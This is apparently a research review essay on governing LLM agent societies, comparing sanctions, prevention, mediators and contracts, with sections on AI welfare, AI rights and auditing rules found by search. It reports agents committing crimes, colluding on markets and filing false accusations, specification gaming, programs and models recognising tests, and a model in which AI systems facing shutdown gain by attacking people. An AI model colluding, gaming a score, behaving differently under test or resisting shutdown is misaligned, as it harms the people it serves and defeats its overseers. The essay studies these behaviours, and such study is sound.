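*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares punishment with its alternatives in a market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods and gained only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and give nothing in return.

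The researchers ran each mechanism once for 200 rounds. After round 50 they began adding simple programs that always cheat, and by the last 50 rounds these made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows the average gain of the original agents.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, before the cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Cutting trade links, with public reputations | 339 | 1,352 |
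| Central monitor with warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a payment for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputations only | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court for complaints | 206 | 852 |
| Peer punishment | 189 | 685 |

If both sides of a trade delegated to this software mediator, it exchanged the goods and neither could cheat. The mediator charged no fee, and agents used it for 58 per cent of trades. This is a form of prevention, although agents could choose whether to use it.

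Two coercive mechanisms, the central monitor and cutting links to cheats (a form of exclusion), also beat communication alone. The monitor produced the most equal results, with a Gini coefficient of 0.07 against 0.22 for mediation. So the market results are evidence against punishment by peers and this particular court, but not against sanctions in general.

Ng and Shen's explanation for the failure of peer punishment, that agents left it to others, can't be complete. If nobody had punished, agents should have earned about as much as they did with communication alone, but they earned 40 per cent less even before the cheats arrived. Either they were already punishing one another, as groups without rules did in the public goods game, or having the option to punish somehow disrupted trade.

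Contracts, the most successful mechanism in *CoopEval*, did worse here than no mechanism. Each contract needed its own proposal, review and signatures. Agents could still trade without one, but they made only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with communication alone. They also broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due, even though the payment for breach was twice what a traded unit was worth. A contract covering many transactions might have avoided some of the paperwork.

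Each mechanism was run only once, so the smaller gaps between scores could be due to chance. When the researchers replaced the simple cheats with hostile language models, the mediator's score ranged from 1,350 to 1,773 across six versions. Chance is less likely to explain why peer punishment came last, because its score was so far behind the others.

### A town that refuses crimes

*Guardrails Between Agents*, the study with the simulated town, compares prevention and sanctions more directly. The town is a reconstruction of Emergence World, a simulation by the company Emergence AI in which ten language-model agents lived together for 15 simulated days. The agents could work, vote and make laws, though nothing enforced those laws, and they could also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson.

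Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that the outcome depended heavily on the model. In some worlds the agents governed themselves by discussion, while the world running on Grok 4.1 Fast turned violent and lost all ten agents within four days. The agents in the GPT-5-mini world also all died, but with little violence. Judging from the logs, they appear to have died because they ran out of energy, not because of crime.

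The original software isn't public, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from its published prompts, rules and logs. Their version had ten agents, 39 tools and runs of two or three days. All the agents ran on the same Grok model, which they chose as the worst case. They ran four studies with a total of 79 main runs, and registered their hypotheses for each study in advance.

Two of the three researchers designed the protocol they were testing, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They disclose this and published every run and the code. The protocol keeps a signed record of every action and can block an action before it takes effect.

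When the software blocked all four crime tools, crime necessarily fell to zero in every run, because agents couldn't commit crimes with tools that didn't work. Even so, one of the three protected worlds in the first study collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. Signing every action without blocking or punishing any made no clear difference.

The second study added sanctions. A victim or witness could report a crime at the police station. If the report was upheld, the offender lost influence, which determined its pay. In one version, reports succeeded about as often as they do in New South Wales. In the other, the signed record proved every report of a real crime.

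| Condition (five runs each) | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Sanctions, ordinary proof | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, proof from the record | 260 | 9 |
| Crime tools refused | 0 | 0 |

Anchor, one of the ten characters, has instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", and it committed 90 per cent of the crimes in the second study. Total crime rose when the researchers introduced sanctions, but crimes by the other nine agents fell by more than half. That looks like deterrence, at least for agents not told to cause conflict, but it may be chance, because there were only five runs per condition and their results varied widely.

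Few agents walked to the police station, so the third study let them report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. With the record as evidence, 92 per cent of reports were proven, compared with 42 per cent under ordinary proof, and there were 118 crimes instead of 154. The prompt also told agents that reported crimes were always proven, so the warning itself may have caused the difference in the number of crimes.

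Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour, which was also the interval between an agent's actions. In the third study, offenders attacked agents that had reported them 32 times. Hyland-Wood and colleagues interpret these attacks as retribution, but they don't compare them with how often other agents were victims, and Anchor committed more than 20 crimes in an average run.

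The sanctions were also too weak to deter an agent that weighed gains against losses. The researchers roughly estimated that intimidating someone gained an agent 80 points of influence and that a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points if every report was proven and 34 at the usual rate of proof, both less than the gain. A penalty of about 245 would have made the expected loss exceed the gain if every report was proven. Anchor might have ignored that penalty too, because its written reasoning treated being reported as further conflict.

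### When the enforcer cheats

In the first three studies, the software that ran the town was honest. The fourth divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them, which owned Anchor, run the platform. In five runs the researchers programmed this host to cheat. It let its own agents' crimes through, erased them from the log and filed false reports against agents of the other two organisations.

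Anchor committed 71 crimes in those runs, and the host rejected all 42 complaints about them. The host upheld all 55 false reports, each of which led to a sanction against an innocent agent. Agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations also filed false reports against rivals, but in the runs with Anchor the judge was on the accuser's side.

The researchers then replaced the host with a record that each organisation checked for itself. An action went ahead only if both of the other organisations accepted it, and the host's organisation could no longer judge its own agents. The same attempts at cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. The researchers acknowledge that this result followed from the design. A dishonest organisation could presumably reject its rivals' legitimate actions, but they didn't test this.

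The design did not specify how the agents would respond to the dishonest host. Members of the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. Nobody proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation. An operator therefore shouldn't count on agents to notice that an enforcer is corrupt.

### What prevention cannot do

Crime was easy to block in the town because each crime had its own tool with no honest use. Most real tools have both honest and dishonest uses, such as a payment tool that an agent can use to pay a supplier or bribe an official. Software can check who is calling a tool and how often, but it can't reliably tell whether a permitted message will mislead its reader. A list of forbidden actions also has to be complete. When the researchers allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their quota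 of intimidation and switched to punching.

Some offences consist entirely of permitted actions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied two companies, each run by a language model, that sell the same two products. In each round, the companies decide how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. They can raise their profits by dividing the market so that each dominates one product. No single production decision is an offence, so there is no obvious decision to block.

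The researchers compared markets without rules, markets with a written ban on collusion, and markets with public rules and sanctions. In the third type, a program looked for signs of market division and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Companies could regain good standing by changing their behaviour. The researchers rated collusion from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

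| 90 runs each | Average collusion rating | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% |
| Public rules with sanctions | 1.8 | 6% |

Collusion fell with all six combinations of models. The program used its sanctions often, issuing 427 fines and penalising or warning somebody in 81 of the 90 runs. This is the best evidence so far that sanctions can change what language-model agents do. The companies had instructions to maximise profit, which fines reduce. But Anchor had instructions to create conflict, so losing influence took away nothing it had been told to pursue.

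Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were testing their own framework, and their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the advice that came with them. Companies subject to sanctions also received regular notices of their status and advice to spread production across both products. A version with the notices but no fines would show how much the advice achieved by itself. The program checked for the same signs of market division that determined the collusion rating, so companies may have learned to avoid those signs without competing much harder. Suspending one of two companies also leaves the other with a temporary monopoly, though this happened only 12 times.

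An operator could have prevented this by rejecting any production plan that was too specialised. But it would need to know how much specialisation is normal, which depends on each company's costs and on demand. If the operator misjudges this, a fine still lets the company choose to specialise and pay.

That choice matters when breaking a rule is justified. Suppose the software collected 10 tokens from every player in the public goods game, and the pool multiplier then fell to 0.75. Each agent would end every round with 7.5 tokens instead of 10 and could not prevent the loss. The evolved punishment rule is almost as bad, because the threatened penalty is larger than what a lone agent would gain by holding back. Under a contract with an 8-token payment for breach, an agent would still gain 0.75 tokens by holding back, so all six would hold back and pay. Each would then receive 8 tokens from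 the others' payments and finish with 10. A moderate penalty therefore lets agents abandon a rule that has become harmful, unlike a complete block or a very severe penalty.

The payment has to be close to what an agent normally gains by breaking the rule. A payment of 8 tokens also releases agents from contributing at multipliers between 1 and 1.2, where contributing would still benefit the group slightly. But the group loses much less from that than from being unable to stop contributing when the multiplier is 0.75.

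Prevention also requires somebody to control the software through which agents act, and the dishonest host shows what happens if that party can't be trusted. Mediators raise the same problem, since agents that delegate depend on whoever runs the mediator to follow the published plan. An operator with one agent on somebody else's platform can't block other agents' actions or install a mediator. But it can refuse to deal with agents that cheated before, which is all it needs to be able to do to sustain cooperation through repeated play.

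## Is it wrong to coerce AI agents?

A penalty seems easier to defend if the agent has agreed to it. But the lack of agreement matters only if the penalty wrongs somebody, and many engineers would say that a program cannot be wronged.

### A penalty as a signal

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) rejects the engineering view of punishing AI agents. On this view, when an agent loses three tokens in the public goods game, all that happens is that it reads a smaller number before its next move. The number is meant to change the agent's output, much like an error message, and pitying the agent would be a mistake. The paper compares this view with how engineers think about an elevator, which is safe because of its construction and follows no instructions.

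Sekatskaya objects that language models do follow instructions. A model has to read a safety rule and work out what it requires. A threat to destroy the model can succeed only if people keep the power to carry it out and the model in some practical sense values its own survival. A fine works only if the agent acts as though tokens matter, so someone who defends punishment because it changes behaviour can't also say that agents are indifferent to it.

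But even a system that can't be wronged may act as though something matters to it. A chess program moves its queen out of danger, so an opponent can steer it with threats, yet hardly anyone thinks that capturing the queen wrongs the program. The engineering view requires only that nothing is good or bad *for* the system. That seems very plausible for six copies of one model playing a 40-round game with a memory of 25 messages. It is harder to be sure of this for every system that an operator might someday put under the same rule, and the claim doesn't cover the people who use the agents.

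### Moral risk under uncertainty

A person can take AI welfare seriously without believing that today's agents suffer. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or will have agency robust enough to give them interests. It recommends that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and robust agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

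Much of the argument's force comes from the scale involved. *The stakes of AI moral status* points out that AI systems could soon do most of civilisation's thinking, so a mistake about their moral status could be enormous. An automated search for rules also imposes many penalties. Suppose an operator's simulations impose a million fines, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that fines harm the agents that receive them. The expected number of harms is then a thousand. But nobody knows how to estimate that probability. And if all the agents run on one model, probably either every fine is a harm or none is, so the risk doesn't average out as it would across a million unrelated patients.

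The evidence so far on whether models feel pain is suggestive but hard to interpret. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes a "pain direction", a pattern of internal activity in 25 language models that responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that models also act on such representations, but notes that the usual method of finding them can pick up properties that merely accompany the intended one. A model that learned to predict human writing would need some representation of pain whether or not it feels any. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) cites sceptics who think that consciousness probably requires a living organism, or that language models lack the neural features associated with it.

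Some companies already take precautions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic published a welfare assessment with its Opus 4 model and let some models end persistently abusive conversations. The same work also warns that people who see feelings in a program that has none may become dependent on it or easy to manipulate.

### Lost tokens, removal and deletion

Whether losing a token can harm an agent depends on what welfare is. Cassel and colleagues distinguish theories on which welfare consists of good and bad experiences from theories on which it consists of satisfying one's preferences. On an experience theory, the loss harms the agent only if reading about it feels like something to the agent. On a preference theory, the loss could harm even an agent that feels nothing, provided that it really wants the tokens. But an aim that comes from the prompt for one game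 is a weak basis for saying that the agent has an interest in keeping them.

Preference theories also pose a problem for anyone who favours prevention over punishment. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) summarises an analysis by Moret of two main risks to AI welfare. One is training that conflicts with a system's goals, and the other is overly restrictive constraints on its behaviour, which stop it from achieving those goals. If Moret is right, blocking an agent's action with software can frustrate the agent as much as deterring it with a threat.

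The case for harm is stronger with removal, but the punishment rule had little to do with that. In the 180 runs that Niranjani and colleagues reported, the human-designed Overseer removed about 720 agents. Even so, little ends when a player is removed, because the software only stops prompting the model for that player's moves. The same model keeps playing the others, and the removed player's short history would have ended with the game anyway.

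An agent that has built up memories and commitments over months would lose more. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that such a system may have interests even if nobody has settled whether it is conscious, so deleting it without saving its contents, or irreversibly changing its memories, may harm it. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish deletion from suspension, in which the operator stores the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the system's current state so that it can restart the system later. They argue that a suspended system experiences nothing and gives up no future opportunities, but accept that permanent suspension amounts to deletion. The claim about opportunities is doubtful for a trading agent, because the market carries on without it.

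Alexander and Simon cite Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights wouldn't by itself preserve a particular agent, because its memories are usually stored elsewhere. Saving the memories of the agents in the public goods game would take a few pages of text per agent.

Cassel and colleagues point out that earlier work on AI welfare lists confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as harms unless they are justified, yet these are standard tools for overseeing AI. An operator who ruled them out would have no way to stop a dangerous agent. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* reaches a more usable conclusion, that welfare precautions should be proportionate to the evidence and the possible harm, and need not prevent shutdown or correction.

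Some researchers already work like this. For *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), they artificially strengthened internal states of loss and blame in an agent running on the model Gemma. At four times the natural strength, the agent wrote distressed text about itself, so they ran the main experiments at only twice. They ended each episode by telling the agent that it had been a simulation. They call this a precaution and draw no conclusion about the model's inner states.

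AI systems now write such experiments too. Cassel and colleagues asked five models to build tests that put another model in an impossible situation. The instructions did not mention giving the subject a way to leave, but Claude Opus 4.8 included one in 29 per cent of its tests, GPT-5.5 in 18 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2 per cent. If a model writes the simulations for a rule search, whether they include such protections may depend on which model the operator uses.

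### Rights as a way to avoid conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for AI rights on grounds that don't depend on whether AI systems can suffer. They consider future systems that are at least as capable as people and whose goals partly conflict with human ones. The law treats AI systems as property, so an owner may shut down or reprogram such a system at will, which gives the system a reason to act first. In their model, each side's payoff is 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

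Threatening penalties doesn't help, because a system that expects its owner to shut it down has nothing more to lose. Likewise, a fine means little to a player certain that the Overseer is about to remove it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would help much by itself, because people would lose something by honouring it and AI systems would therefore have reason to distrust the promise.

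"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Contracts allow two sides that distrust each other to trade. In the paper's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

This arithmetic is more fragile than they suggest. They write that if the two sides valued later trades less than earlier ones, cooperation would usually just need more trades to be the better choice. With these payoffs, that is true only if the discount is tiny. A side that values each trade 0.1 per cent less than the one before will never value the whole series at more than 3,000, however many trades it includes. The figures are only illustrative, and larger trades would fix the problem, but peace would then depend on how patient AI systems are and how much they gain from trading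 with people.

Another objection is that property rights would let AI systems buy the computing power and influence they need to win a conflict. Salib and Goldstein reply that a system would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it gained more from attacking than from trading, and that the law could make its rights conditional on not building up the means to harm people. But someone must be able to enforce that condition, which becomes harder as the systems grow richer. Their proposal also keeps a good deal of coercion, since courts would force anyone who breaks a contract to pay, although AI systems could go to court too.

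Critics of AI rights, including Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, worry that such rights would make it harder to switch AI systems off. Alexander and Simon answer that courts already restrict some people's liberty in order to protect others, for example in quarantine, and that suspending an AI system is a restriction of that kind. They think no current system meets the criteria for legal personhood.

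### The person behind the agent

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when rival booking agents reserve tables their users may not want. Restaurants overbook in response, and hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty. An automated search for rules could easily respond with exclusion, for example by banning any agent that cancels three bookings in a month from the platform for 30 days.

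Suppose 1,000 people use agents on the platform and 50 of the agents make speculative bookings. The rule catches 45 of those 50, but also 2 per cent of the other 950, which is 19 people. One of the 19 is a woman who books for her father, whose illness often forces a late change of plan. Whatever her agent's moral status, she can't book a table for his birthday. Of the 64 people who lose access, 30 per cent had agents that made no speculative bookings. The platform may never notice these mistakes, because fewer tables stand empty and its satisfaction figures cover only the people who still have access.

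The platform can reasonably reply that speculative bookings keep other people from eating out too, perhaps hundreds of them, and that she could telephone the restaurant or use another service. That is a good defence if she really can, but she can't if every restaurant nearby takes bookings only through the platform. The same rule would do far more damage at a pharmacy or a bank.

A ban may also be unfair to some of the 45 people whose agents did make speculative bookings. The agent's developer chose that strategy, so they may not have known about the spare tables. A ban penalises them but not the developer, who could change the strategy. A deposit that diners get back when they turn up or cancel in time would discourage speculation and still let the woman book, although it would be harder on people with little money.

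### Imposing a rule that works

One could argue that if a rule leaves people better off, asking for their agreement first only delays the benefit. Nobody waits for every driver to accept a speed limit, for example. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued more carefully that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than following their own judgement would. The evolved rules easily meet this condition with a pool multiplier of 1.5, but not with one of 0.75, because the agents would then be better off ignoring them.

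Even someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to let people object. Trivedi and colleagues argue that open procedures let those affected supply information the rule-maker lacks, contest outcomes and demand justifications. The woman in the example knows why her bookings fall through, but the platform doesn't. Trivedi and colleagues also hold that a decision made without due process lacks legitimacy even when it is technically correct, and that people resist or withdraw from arrangements they see as illegitimate.

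Seth Lazar, a philosopher who writes about algorithmic governance, asks separately what someone uses power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right person to have it. High average welfare helps answer only the first question.

An operator's obligations depend on who owns the agents. A company that runs all six agents for its own purposes needs nobody's permission to fine them, assuming the agents have no moral standing. Once other people's agents join, their owners are subject to the rule too. Abizadeh argues that a state must justify its border controls to the foreigners it keeps out as well as to its citizens, and a platform that turns agents away is in a similar position towards their owners. Requiring every owner's consent would be too much, since one speculator could block the rule. Requiring the platform to give reasons and hear appeals would demand much less. A vote among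 the agents would be poor evidence that their owners consent.

### The moral content of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2

An appeal against a particular decision cannot change the objective that produced the rule. The economist Zoë Hitzig describes a "normative gap" between mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to reach a stated goal, and theories of justice. The stability score has such a gap, although Kumar and colleagues give moral reasons for its parts. Productivity represents the utilitarian aim of maximising the total, survival represents John Rawls's concern for the worst-off, and conflict represents the harm that agents do to others. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that any such formula requires value judgements. They justify the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 only by saying that productivity should come first while survival and cooperation still count.

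Those weights determine how much productivity offsets a loss elsewhere in the score. Losing one agent of six lowers the score by 0.05, the same as a 10-point fall in productivity. In the public goods game, 10 points is 360 tokens for the whole group over 40 rounds. If the number of removals depended on the rules, a search would favor rules that removed one more agent whenever they gained the group more than 360 tokens. In Niranjani and colleagues' gridworld, one attack or theft counts as much as four points of productivity, whoever the victim is.

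The survival term is also a weak version of Rawls's idea, which concerns how well the worst-off person does, because it measures only how many agents survive. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, it added the same 0.10 to every score except that of the rules telling agents to attack, so it did not affect the choice among the others.

Now suppose somebody thinks that violence matters more than output, and swaps the weights on productivity and conflict.

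| Rules | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 | 0.160 |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.332 | 0.157 |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 0.282 |

The evolved rules still rank first, but the other two narrowly swap places. The "harmless" rules forbid attacks and theft outright, while Claude's rules allow them when they are necessary for survival. Whether survival can excuse violence is a moral question, and here the answer depends on two numbers that look like technical settings. Trivedi and colleagues argue more generally that every objective favours some values over others, and so settles disagreements that a democracy deliberately leaves open.

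### A rule that nobody wrote

People are responsible for the sentence telling agents to punish free-riders, even though no person wrote it. Niranjani and colleagues put the punishment move into the game, set how much the punisher gives up and how much the target loses, chose the score, and kept the winning rules fixed for the whole simulation. An optimizer has no reluctance to punish, as they point out, so the people who run it have to supply any restraint.

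The search can't share the blame. Alexander and Simon, following John Locke, explain that responsibility requires someone who persists over time and can answer for past actions. A search procedure can't do that, and neither can most language-model agents. This is a reason not to punish those agents on the ground that they deserve it. A fresh copy of a model with no record of an offence can't answer for it, so a penalty makes sense only as an incentive.

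Once an operator has read and approved a rule, it matters little to the rule's fairness who or what wrote it. A lone free-rider would still lose 15 tokens if a committee had written the same rule, and legislatures often adopt laws that other people drafted. But a rule's origin does affect how much work it takes to approve. A human author can usually explain what a rule is for and which cases it doesn't fit, whereas a search produces only a score. If the woman who can't book a table asks why the limit is three cancellations instead of five, "it scored best" gives her no reason she can dispute. The operator has to find a better reason or change the limit.

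An operator can read the three evolved rules for the public goods game in a minute, but nobody can read a neural network such as Koster and colleagues' planner that way, so approving one means relying on tests of its behavior. An operator who installs either without checking it is still responsible for what follows, because nobody forced them to install it. The designers of the search share the responsibility if they hid a known danger, but that doesn't reduce the operator's.

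## What should be checked before a discovered rule is used?

An operator who has to answer for a rule will start by reading it. Kumar and colleagues see readability as a major advantage of evolving written rules, because the search produces "human-readable rules that can be inspected, audited, and modified". Their example is a gridworld rule that agents should broadcast only when they find two or more units of a resource. A reader can work out from this rule when agents will communicate.

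Reading a rule does catch some faults. Under the evolved punishment rule, each agent must punish every player who contributed less than 10 tokens in the previous round ("Do this for each such player") but must "never spend more than one punishment token in a round". If there are two free-riders, no agent can obey both instructions. The agents run on one model and read the same text, so they may well all pick the same target. Four contributors would then take 12 tokens from one free-rider and none from the other, although both did the same thing. An editor could fix this by telling agents to choose a target at random.

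Other faults can't be found by reading the rule. Niranjani and colleagues told the model that wrote the rules that players have one action per round and that contributing is compulsory. If the software enforces that limit, an agent that punishes can't contribute, so the others have to punish it in the next round. The limit isn't in the players' own instructions, so an agent can probably punish and contribute in the same round, but confirming this requires checking the software or the logs. The same rule text raised earnings when the pool multiplier was 1.5 and lowered them when it was 0.75. A rule's effects depend on the incentives, who is in the group and what the search was rewarded for, and an auditor can't learn any of these from the rule alone.

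### How searches exploit a score

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which an AI system solved a task in a way its developers hadn't expected. In one of the best known, developers trained an agent on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and hitting other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

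Designers rewarded agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then attack again instead of destroying the units. A rule search rewarded for the number of violations caught could similarly favor rules that let offenders continue, so that there are more violations to catch.

Adding a second model as judge isn't enough, because it may accept the first model's claims about its own work. In one system, a language model wrote programming puzzles and a second model judged which skills each puzzle required. During one experiment, the writer added comments claiming skills that the code didn't need, and the judge copied the claims. The researchers fixed this by showing the judge only the code. Niranjani and colleagues' prompt for rating candidate rules favoured strategic punishment,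 and the search produced a rule named "MinimalPunishFreeRider". There is no sign that the name influenced anything, but showing a judge only the agents' behaviour would rule out any such influence.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that new objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation". They chose cases that were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such failures happen, and none of the cases above involves rules for an agent society. But the failures occur across very different methods, and more capable searches sometimes find exploits that weaker ones missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. It learned to eat a mold that causes hallucinations. When a nearby monster then looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. Earlier methods had not found this trick. An operator who upgrades the model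 that writes the rules should therefore repeat the tests, even if the objective hasn't changed.

### The punishment rule's record

The table lists checks for each stage and how the evolved punishment rule has done on them. In the last column, "argument" means that the check is supported by reasoning, not by an experiment that tested the check itself.

| Check | Result for the punishment rule | Support for the check |
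|---|---|---|
| **Search** | | |
| Milder alternatives available | Failed: no contracts, rewards or automatic collection | Agent experiments |
| Cap on what a target can lose | Failed: the rule limits only the punisher's spending | Argument |
| A price on sanctions, threats and monitoring | Failed: a tiny price on punishment, none on the rest | Theory and argument |
| Several results instead of one sum | Failed: the search maximised one score | Agent experiments |
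| **Simulation** | | |
| Good results over repeated runs | Passed, as one of three rules | Agent experiments |
| Same test without the rule | Never faced | Standard experimental method |
| Changed incentives | Passed at a multiplier of 1.0, failed at 0.75 | Agent experiments |
| Dishonest agents and false accusers | Never faced | Agent experiments |
| A different model | Never faced | Agent experiments |
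| Count of innocent agents punished | Never faced | Agent experiments |
| **Deployment** | | |
| Named approver, reasons and appeal | Never faced | Law for people, argument |
| Graduated penalties | Failed: same penalty for every breach | Field studies of people |
| Expiry date | Failed: none | Argument |
| Tested way to suspend the rule | Never faced | Argument |

Some of these failures are easy to fix, and a research team that makes no claims about deployment had no reason to set an expiry date. The missing simulation tests matter more, because without them nobody knows whether the rule has any effect.

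### During the search

The designers of a search decide which sanctions it can use. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which restricting the available options worked well. Researchers trained a neural network to control the plasma in a fusion reactor, and it succeeded by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put dangerous strain on the machine. The team removed those coils from its options and retrained it, and the new controller kept the plasma stable.

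In another case, two researchers used an evolutionary search to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitors that engineers normally use. The search instead built a radio receiver, which scored almost perfectly by picking up signals from computers in the laboratory. Removing the "punish" action might likewise lead a search to another way of hurting free-riders, such as refusing to contribute. Designers should therefore add a better option as well as removing a bad one. In the public goods game, that could be a contract or automatic collection.

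A cap on severity should limit the target's total loss. The evolved rule limits each punisher to one token, so the target's loss grows with the group. A lone free-rider loses 15 tokens in a group of six and would lose 57 in a group of 20, although free-riding in the larger group would gain it only 9.25. In the six-player game, a cap of 8 tokens would still deter a lone free-rider when the multiplier is 1.5 and would let agents stop contributing when it is 0.75. But by Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's condition, the capped punishment stops deterring free-riding once the rates of false accusations and missed violations add up to more than about 6 per cent.

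Lowering a rule's score only for the punishments that agents carry out isn't enough, because a threat that everyone obeys then incurs no deduction. A search could instead subtract, say, 0.001 from the score for each token that a rule threatens to take from one agent in a round. The threat of 15 tokens would lower the score by 0.015, so the punishment rule would survive only if it earned the group more than 108 extra tokens over the game, 3 per cent of the maximum. The size of the deduction is a matter of judgement, but any deduction above zero would remove threats that have no effect. Monitoring should also lower the score slightly each time an agent looks at another's contribution, so that the search has to find how much monitoring the group needs.

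Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weights to show that their choice didn't matter. Of the three sets of rules they compared, the evolved rules always scored highest, followed by the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules and then the rules telling agents to attack. That order would hold under any positive weights, because the evolved rules were better than the second set on productivity and equal on survival and conflict, and the second set was better than the third on all three. The test left out the rules written by Claude, which do change rank depending on the weights.

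Reporting results separately would also show what the score omits. Kumar and colleagues define a gridworld society as successful only if it completes both projects and at least one member of each team survives, but the stability score includes neither condition. A run whose only two survivors are on the same team is a failure, yet it can score 0.6, the maximum. An operator could set minimum standards for the results that matter most, such as success and the earnings of the worst-off agent, and let the search maximise the rest.

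A winning rule's search score also tends to overstate its performance, because luck helps a candidate win. Kumar and colleagues' best rules scored 0.577 during the search but averaged 0.556 over ten runs. Niranjani and colleagues chose which evolved rules to report by their average score over the same ten runs they used for the comparison. That probably made little difference in the public goods game, where all ten scores were close to the maximum, but a final test should use new runs.

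### In simulation

The most informative missing test, and one of the easiest, is to delete the punishment rule, keep the other two rules and run the game ten times at each of two multipliers, 1.5 and 0.75. Niranjani and colleagues report that a run usually takes 1.5 to 2.5 hours, so the 20 runs would take 30 to 50 hours of computing. Scores under the evolved rules varied so little that ten runs should reveal a difference of about 0.01, provided scores vary no more without the punishment rule. If nothing changed, an operator could drop the punishment rule without loss, at least with those agents.

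The same comparison should then include agents that misuse punishment. One or two of the six players could be told to punish contributors, or to punish anyone who punishes them. If agents can report each other, the test also needs false accusers. Ye and Steinhardt found that agents filed more false reports after fine-tuning on more bad advice and insecure code, while varying the number of agents from 16 to 64 made no meaningful difference. This suggests that a modest simulation can reveal the problem, though it should include several degrees of bad behaviour.

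Testing the rule on different models is just as important, because agents on different models use the same power to punish very differently. An operator who plans to admit other developers' agents should test groups that mix models as well as groups running on a single new model.

It takes many test games to show that a rule rarely leads to wrongful punishment. Ten public goods games contain 1,800 decisions about contributing. Even if none of these decisions is wrongly punished, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 600, by the usual statistical rule that zero events in *n* trials is consistent with a rate of up to 3/*n*. At that rate, an operator whose agents make 10,000 such decisions a day would face about 17 wrongful punishments a day. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes 17 games without an error, or more if errors come in clusters, as they would if one faulty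 record misled every player.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Dharna and colleagues recall an experiment from 2001 in which researchers removed any self-copying program that multiplied faster than its parent in a separate test. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves until it was over. Language models can notice tests too. When Anthropic hid a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents, Claude 3 Opus remarked that someone might have put it there to test its attention. So operators should also begin with a small, closely watched deployment and compare the agents' behaviour there with their behaviour in the simulations.

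### At deployment

A named person with the authority to refuse the rule should have to approve it before it is used. Whether the rule seems plausible is a poor basis for that decision, because academics in Alsobay and colleagues' study predicted the effects of punishment badly. The approver needs the test results, including the settings in which the rule failed, and should record the reason for each of the rule's limits. Anyone the rule penalises can later be given those reasons.

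An appeal is useful only if somebody can undo the penalty. Peer punishment makes this hard because the target's three tokens disappear. With an administered penalty, the software can hold a fine in a separate account for a few rounds and return it if the appeal succeeds. Suspensions should be short while an appeal is pending, since nobody can give an agent back the trades it missed.

The best-known case for graduated penalties comes from *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's study of communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Ostrom found that these communities typically began with a small penalty and increased it for repeated or serious offences. When someone breaks a rule by mistake or in an emergency, a small penalty reminds them that others are watching, without driving them away. The communities usually had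 other strengths, including cheap ways to settle disputes and a say in the rules for members, so it isn't possible to tell from the field evidence how much the graduated penalties achieved by themselves.

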